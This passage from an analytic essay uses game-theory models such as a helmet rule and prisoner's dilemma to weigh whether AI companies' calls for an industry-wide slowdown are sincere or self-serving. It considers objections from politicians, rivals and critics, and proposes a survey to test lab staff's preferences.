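David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, objected that companies did not need the government to slow them down. The easiest way not to build superintelligence, he wrote, "is for you to agree not to build it". But a player who goes bareheaded can consistently support a helmet rule, because he is worse off if he alone wears a helmet and better off if everyone does. Sacks is right, however, that an insincere executive could make the same statement without giving anything up. The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity, and OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's later six-week delay, described in the previous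 section, count in their favor.

The companies also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. AI companies also have no equivalent of a hockey league, which can make a rule for all its teams. Amodei therefore said that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that companies did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start building confidence in one another's safety. Both may be right, since shared testing standards probably raise fewer legal problems than an agreement to release fewer models.

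### Those who do not want to slow down

According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing his own company's delay of a Muse model. If he believes that each company will hold back when its own model is dangerous, he is describing the contest in which the harm deters both rivals without a rule, and the helmet model does not apply to such companies.

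Others at Meta disagree with him. Its chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later wrote that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. The race models treat each company as having one set of preferences. An outsider applying them to Meta would have to decide whose preferences count, and the chief executive has the most say over what the company does.

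President Trump immediately rejected Amodei's proposal because the United States might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* reported that Senator Ted Cruz called a pause impossible because China would not pause, and said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots". The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar argument in March. According to the summary of his article on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, the government may be tempted to slow down, but America's enemies won't.

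These objections are mostly about whether a rule could bind everyone. If China keeps racing, a rule for American companies makes them like the only player in a helmet. Someone who believes that can still prefer that both countries slow down. Cruz, for instance, compared two outcomes in which somebody builds the robots and did not say whether he would prefer that nobody did. But a president who values the lead for its own sake might prefer a race his country is winning to a slowdown that lets its rival catch up, and the third condition would then fail for him.

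China seems to have rejected the proposal too. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* links to a Rest of World article headlined "China rejects Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development". China may still prefer mutual restraint to a race. Amodei had presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and a country that is behind has little reason to accept a rule designed to keep it behind.

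A party can also oppose restraint because it expects speed to do more good than harm. Amodei himself hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would put off a large benefit. This benefit of speed is *b* in the earlier trap condition, so there would be a trap only if the harm *c* were even larger. Much of the disagreement is about the size of *c*. GZERO Media doubts that AI will end civilization and expects cyberattacks and other serious but limited crises, yet it favors regulation. Someone who expects only limited harm may want a few specific precautions but no general slowdown.

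### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Another objection is that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Horowitz defends open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as important for security, innovation and competition, according to a summary of his podcast (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, called the companies that want competition rules relaxed "a cartel by any other name", The Indian Express reported.

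A leader can have a selfish reason to support a slowdown even if the race is harmless. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 points if both rivals slow down, but only a 55 percent chance if both race, because a fast race gives the follower more opportunities to overtake. Before counting any harm, the leader gains an expected 5 points from a rule that slows both. The follower loses 5, so it supports the rule only if it expects racing to cause it more than 5 points of harm. A follower's support is therefore better evidence of a trap than a leader's.

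By this standard, Amodei's own statement is among the weaker ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei asked to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it, had had two profitable quarters and was approaching a stock market listing. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis is more telling if their companies were behind, but they have other interests too. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk sells Anthropic a large amount of data center capacity. GZERO Media adds that companies struggling to finance and build data centers lose less from a slower pace, since they might have to slow down anyway.

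The critics also have commercial interests. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticized. Jensen Huang, who accused AI companies of stirring up security fears to sell cybersecurity products, runs Nvidia, which sells those companies the chips they use in the race. Because both sides have a stake, neither side's word settles the matter, though either could still be right.

Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on what it requires. A limit on the most advanced models binds the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model while the leader paces itself. Requiring every developer to pay for expensive audits would burden small companies more. The incumbency objection is strongest when the leaders write the rules. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to that risk by asking to join Anthropic's evaluator program.

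Even if every company sincerely wanted restraint, that would not prove that a rule is good for everyone else, since customers may lose more than the companies save. Gomez's cartel accusation is that customers and smaller firms would bear such a loss. But if the public shares the hazard, it also gains from a rule that prevents a disaster. The companies' support doesn't measure either that gain or the customers' loss.

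### What better evidence would look like

A statement is more convincing if the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman said on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling a listing ill-advised given concerns about AI safety. He may have given up very little, because International Business Times reports that his chief financial officer had recently told employees to expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest. Coxon's resignation is the stronger signal, though it shows only one employee's view.

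A survey could include people who do not sign letters or resign. In the surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher estimates the risk at 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't show how fast researchers want AI development to go, because two who both say 5 percent may disagree about whether faster cures are worth the risk. A better survey would draw a random sample of staff and executives from every frontier company, promise them anonymity, and ask them to rank four outcomes: everyone slows down, everyone races, only their own company slows down, or only its rivals slow down.

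Anyone who would rather have everyone race than everyone slow down would not fit the helmet model. Among the rest, those whose first choice was for only their rivals to slow down would have prisoner's dilemma preferences, and those whose first choice was for everyone to slow down could be in an assurance game. The NHL's players could have answered the same four questions about helmets in 1969.
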